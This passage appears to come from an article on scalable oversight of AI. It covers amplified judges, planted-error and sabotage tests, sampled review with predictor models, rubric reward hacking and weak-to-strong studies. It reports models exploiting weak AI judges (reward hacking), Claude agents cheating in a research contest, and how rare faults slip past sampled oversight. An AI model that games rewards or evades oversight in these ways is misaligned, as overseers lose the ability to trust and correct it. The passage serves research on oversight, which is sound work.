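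A later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, argues that the most competent judge may be one who remains uncertain, because philosophers haven't settled what values are. An overseer who must rate every answer from 0 to 1 needs some way to record that uncertainty. Otherwise, the AI will learn from ratings of 0.5 that could mean either "half good" or "nobody knows".

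### When judges agree, or don't change their minds

Without an answer key, developers can compare several amplified judges. If the judges disagree about a factual question, at least one is wrong. The more independent the judges are, the more their agreement supports their answer.

If two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 68% of the questions and are right on 94% of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still right on only 80%. The second pair looks more reliable but gives the developers less information.

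Two overseers who use the same AI assistant, read the same papers and trained at the same university may share most of their blind spots. To make their judgements more independent, developers could give them assistants from different companies and different evidence to start from. Some overseers should also work without AI, since people and AI tend to make different mistakes.

On questions of value, two judges may agree only because they grew up in the same culture. If a question has no single correct answer, they may also disagree without either being mistaken.

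Another option is to strengthen one overseer in stages and see whether the verdict changes. A reviewer might judge an alignment method after one hour, after ten, and after a hundred with a better assistant. If the verdict changes at the last stage, the developers know the earlier stages weren't enough. If it stays the same, the reviewer may have reached the truth or may be missing the same thing each time. Physicists, for example, believed in the aether for decades. On ethical questions, a late change could also mean that long reflection has altered the reviewer's values rather than corrected an error.

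Developers can test how well agreement and stability indicate a correct answer by using questions that have since been settled. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after an AI's training data ends, so that the AI can't know the result. Carlsmith proposes a similar test in which physicists from outside string theory would use AI to try to reproduce recent string theory results that the developers had kept out of its training data. These tests come close to judging real research, but like sandwiching, they favour questions that somebody managed to answer.

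### Planted errors

Developers can also plant errors in research that has no answer key. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI to hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Carlsmith suggests doing the same with subtly bad philosophical arguments. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal in which a company directs an AI to sabotage the company's own research and checks whether its oversight systems detect the sabotage.

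Planted errors can give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain after review. If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, they catch 80%. If they also find 12 real errors, and real errors are equally easy to spot, there were about 15 and three remain. But real errors may be harder to find, because an AI trained on human approval tends to make errors that people miss. If reviewers catch only 20% of real errors, there were about 60 and 48 remain.

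A poor score on planted errors is therefore more informative than a good one. Reviewers who miss simple mistakes shouldn't approve a safety assessment, but finding them all shows only that they can catch errors someone thought of planting. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one AI model defended deliberately wrong answers to science questions, and another rejected most of those answers. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how well human reviewers would do.

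Researchers can plant errors in philosophical arguments to test whether a judge recognises a bad one, because philosophers often agree that an argument is bad even when they disagree about its conclusion. But a judge who finds every flaw in an argument for helping future generations still hasn't learned how much future people matter.

### Do the people responsible understand the work?

Comprehension audits examine the people who approve research instead of the research itself. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose an important piece of AI development, such as a change to how a model learns, and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Those people can't use AI during the meeting. Not everyone has to know everything, but someone on the team must understand each important part.

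The auditors expect people to understand the design and the behaviour of the code thoroughly, and to be familiar with the main findings. If they fail, they must stop developing that work and releasing anything that depends on it until they have fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release products.

Some evidence suggests that such audits could help. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and were not significantly faster on average. They also cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked an automated system more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions. But the audits are still a proposal, so nobody knows how often research teams would fail or whether the audits would prevent serious mistakes.

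An audit can reveal that people have approved work they don't understand, but it can't show that the work is correct when they do. A good nineteenth-century physicist could have explained the aether theory in detail, even though it was wrong. The audits also don't require people to explain a model's behaviour beyond what the industry already knows, so a team could pass while relying on the same mistaken theory of AI behaviour as everyone else, including the auditors.

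## How can training use judgements that are too expensive to collect?

Auditors can question a research team about only a few important pieces of its work, and an overseer with every enhancement could likewise judge only a few of an AI's actions. Consulting AI assistants, thinking for days and waiting for the results would take far too much time and computing power to do for every action in training. But a judgement can guide an AI even if nobody ever makes it, as long as developers can predict what it would have been.

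They could do this in four steps:

1. They draw a small random sample of the AI's actions.
2. An overseer with every available enhancement reviews the sample.
3. A cheap model learns to predict the overseer's verdicts.
4. The AI receives the predicted verdict as its reward for every action, whether or not anyone reviewed it.

Training on contractors' ratings already works this way, except that the contractors look for a few seconds instead of doing the full review. The model that stands in for the overseer predicts how the overseer would rate an action, whereas a distilled model predicts what the overseer would answer.

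In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano suggests training the predictor and the AI at the same time. He also explains why ratings can be more useful than a set of example answers written by people. An AI that learns from example answers gets no credit for a good answer that differs from the person's, and it may face questions that nobody thought to include.

### What a sample costs and what it misses

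Christiano has a simple rule for the cost. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the AI, developers should consult the overseer less than a tenth as often. More generally, if a review costs k times as much as an action, and developers review a share f of the actions, then

cost of reviews = k × f × cost of running the AI

The reviews cost less than the AI as long as f is below 1/k. Christiano adds that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

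Suppose an AI takes a million actions, and its developers can pay for 20,000 hours of review. They could spend about a minute on every action, or pick 2,000 actions at random and spend ten hours on each. With the second option, they would review one action in 500, so the rule allows a review to cost up to 500 times as much as an action. If ten hours of a specialist's time cost $1,000, each action would have to cost at least $2.

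Now suppose that one action in a thousand has a fault that only a ten-hour review would reveal. There are about 1,000 faulty actions in the million, and the developers can expect two of them in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none is

0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%

Rarer faults are much more likely to escape:

| How common the fault is | Faulty actions in the million | Expected in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
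|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 98% |

If the sample contains no example of a fault, the predictor can't learn to mark it down, so training won't teach the AI to avoid it. Two examples may not be enough either, especially if they look different. Even if the overseer finds nothing wrong with any of the 2,000 actions, the developers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1,500 of the million are faulty. That limit may be acceptable for clumsy wording, but not for a fault that could do serious damage the first time it occurs.

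Christiano's essay suggests active learning, which means choosing the cases from which the predictor will learn most. Suppose a quick automatic check flags 20,000 actions as suspicious, and these include half of the 1,000 faulty ones. If all 2,000 reviews go to flagged actions, the overseer will find about 50 faults, instead of the two expected from a random sample. But the predictor's training data will then include none of the faults that the check misses. If the developers split the reviews equally between flagged actions and a random sample of all actions, the overseer would find about 25 faults in the first group and one in the second, and that one might be the only sign that the check misses some faults.

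The developers also can't do all the reviews at the start. As the AI learns, it produces different answers and gets into different situations, so the predictor needs new verdicts throughout training. If the developers spread the 2,000 reviews evenly over 20 rounds, each round gets 100. If a fault first appears in round 15 and affects one action in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that the round's sample won't include it. Slow reviews make this worse, because the AI's behaviour may have changed by the time a verdict arrives.

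Christiano also sees an advantage in asking the overseer which of two answers is better, instead of asking for a score. The overseer then doesn't have to keep adjusting a scale as the AI improves. With scores, an answer that earns 0.8 while the AI is clumsy might deserve only 0.5 later.

Wei Dai wondered whether an AI trained this way could compete with other AIs. An AI with a simple reward can learn exactly what earns it, then search through many actions for the best. If the reward comes from an overseer that uses ten times as much computing power as the AI, the AI may learn only roughly what the overseer rewards. It would also have less computing power left for the search.

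### The AI learns the predictor's mistakes

Even if the sample catches every kind of fault, the AI's reward comes from the predictor, not the overseer, so the AI can gain by doing more of whatever the predictor overrates.

Irving's Go program, whose tricks worked only on the weak opponent it trained against, shows the result. The predictor is like that weak opponent, and the ten-hour review is like a strong one. Irving told 80,000 Hours that several experiments have found the same pattern, in which an AI trained for long enough against a reward of limited quality gets "good at the proxy and bad at the real thing".

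Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this happens. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

The researchers trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger, more expensive one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models, which had no influence on the training, graded the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the training judge's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

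| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Stronger | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Stronger | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When grading medical answers from the untrained model, the weak judge gave undeserved credit on only about 10% of criteria. By the end of training, about two thirds of the model's newly gained credit was undeserved. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

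The panel can be wrong too, although its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. HealthBench, an outside test of health questions, gave a similar result. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so developers who watched only the reward would have continued training.

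The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer didn't say, or for a related point instead of the right one. As an example of the first kind, a criterion might require an answer about chest pain to list the warning signs and say when to call an ambulance, and the judge might give full credit for the list alone. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but the proportions of the three kinds were almost the same.

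A better judge also can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when a model had been trained with the stronger judge, frontier models that marked with the rubric preferred the trained model, but those that marked without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise. The same could happen with an enhanced overseer who spends ten hours on each action but has to mark it against a checklist that omits something important.

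Developers can at least detect when the predictor has stopped working. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger model mark the same answers every 20 training steps. The gap between their marks stays the same if the training judge is always a little too generous, so a growing gap means that the AI is learning to exploit the training judge's mistakes.

The overseer's fresh reviews could serve as the stronger judge. Suppose the predictor agrees with 95 of 100 reviews early in training but only 80 of 100 later. That fall is too large to be chance, so the developers should stop and retrain the predictor. A fall from 95 to 92 could easily be chance, and 100 reviews per round would be too few to tell.

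Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, and in every run it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest marks. But a model can learn everything in a flawed rubric, so this sign can't show whether the rubric is right.

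### Training on flawed judgements

Developers could also accept that most of their judgements will be flawed, and hope that a capable AI learns what the overseer meant instead of copying the overseer's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human overseer:

1. A small model, the teacher, learned a task from correct answers.
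2. The teacher labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. A much larger model, the student, trained only on those labels.
4. For comparison, another copy of the larger model trained on correct answers, which gave the highest score the student could hope for.

They measured how far the student closed the gap between the teacher's score and the highest score, much as researchers compare assisted judges with experts.

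On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap. Encouraging the student to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. This is probably because the student had already learned much of what it needed in earlier training, so the teacher only had to indicate which task to do.

Results were much poorer when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so this task matters most for oversight. Leike, who worked on the study, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the students hardly outperformed their teachers on this task. He took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback won't scale to models smarter than the people who rate them. But he called this reasoning by analogy, since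 people differ from small models.

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which the real problem may be harder than their test. A future AI will probably model human judgement in detail, so it could imitate a person's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 was also trained on a great deal of human writing about tasks like those in the test, but no text shows how a superhuman AI should perform.

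As with human raters, random mistakes by the teacher should do less harm than systematic ones. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) found something similar in a simplified mathematical setting, comparing how fast the student's and teacher's errors shrink as the amount of data grows. If the teacher's errors are mostly random, a well-designed student's error can always shrink faster than the teacher's. If they are mostly systematic, this is possible only in some cases, and if the teacher is already as well tuned as possible, it is not possible.

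*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier work for why students outperform their teachers: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages complicated solutions more strongly, or its training stops before it has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. If stopping early helps, training a capable AI for longer on the same human judgements could make it worse, as happened with the weak medical judge.

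*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and that the teacher's confident mistakes do the most harm on material unfamiliar to the student. It proposes learning when to trust the teacher. Burns and colleagues mention a related approach, in which the overseer labels only the easy cases they can judge reliably and the AI has to extend what it learns to the hard ones. A ten-hour review would let an overseer judge more cases reliably, so developers could combine this approach with sampling.

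In the most striking later result, Anthropic's team of Claude agents recovered nearly all of the gap on small models. When researchers applied the agents' best method to other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming. Some agents also cheated. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries.

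Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the method they tried in production was not the agents' best. It had recovered 78% on the small models, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The method uses the student's own initial judgements to correct the teacher, and they explain that on production data those judgements gave too weak a signal. They suspect that they asked the model for its judgements in the wrong way, and they tried only one way of asking. This first attempt failed, but it doesn't prove that the approach can't work at full scale.

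### What laboratories do in 2026

Two accounts of current practice seem to conflict. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. A few months earlier, Irving had said that every leading laboratory's plan includes some form of scalable oversight, alongside training a model's character and monitoring what it does. He believes that since o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, laboratories have used models to judge the results of tasks and trained on those judgements, but he doesn't "know for certain" because he wasn't working at a laboratory during that period.

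The two accounts are mostly about different things. When a model grades an answer and the grade becomes the reward, no person has to understand the answer or the grade, whereas debate and iterated amplification are supposed to keep a person's judgement central. A laboratory could therefore rely heavily on AI graders without using any of the protocols that Bodkin and colleagues mean. Leike's 2024 talk supports Irving's account of AI graders. He said that developers used models to supply rewards, give feedback based on a written set of principles (a method called constitutional AI), and monitor other models after release.

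Anthropic's own documents fit this reading. Its documentation from September 2026 shows that paid workers still choose between answers. In April it wrote that people have discussed scalable oversight mostly in "theoretical, rather than practical, terms". It also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using production equipment, but the test was not part of the model's normal training.

Nobody has documented using a protocol in production, but this is only moderate evidence that nobody does. Laboratories keep most details of their training secret, although a company that had made debate work on its main model would have good reason to announce it.

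Cost probably explains some of the gap between the plans and the practice. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, note that weak, cheap judges remain a common choice for training with rubrics, partly because better ones cost much more to run. Their model learned to exploit its judge under those conditions. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* adds that even recent work on improving AI judges accepts the improved judge's verdicts without checking them.

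Laboratories have a similar problem with the code that AI writes for them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a post by Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The post describes a stage of adoption, which he says Anthropic has reached, where automatic reviews check the agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. Cherny doesn't mention any check that people understand the code. If people also reviewed a random sample of unflagged work, they could see what the automatic reviews miss.

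Christiano's sampling plan and Shlegeris's essay are both about extending human oversight to such large volumes of AI output, so Bodkin and colleagues' statement that they know of no literature on this problem seems too strong. Both are proposals, though, and neither shows that a laboratory has tried what it proposes.

Irving expects training on models' own judgements to break down eventually. He imagines a perfectly good superintelligent AI going back in time to supervise its own training, which might work even with today's methods. But developers have to work in the opposite order, using weaker and less trustworthy models to supervise stronger ones, and nobody knows whether good behaviour will carry over at each step.

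Christiano gave his own assessment in November 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. According to Patel's summary, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control.

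A few generations may not take long, since Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. Patel says the hope is that AIs will find a better solution while progress is accelerating. Somebody would then have to judge whether that solution works, when the graders might already be failing.
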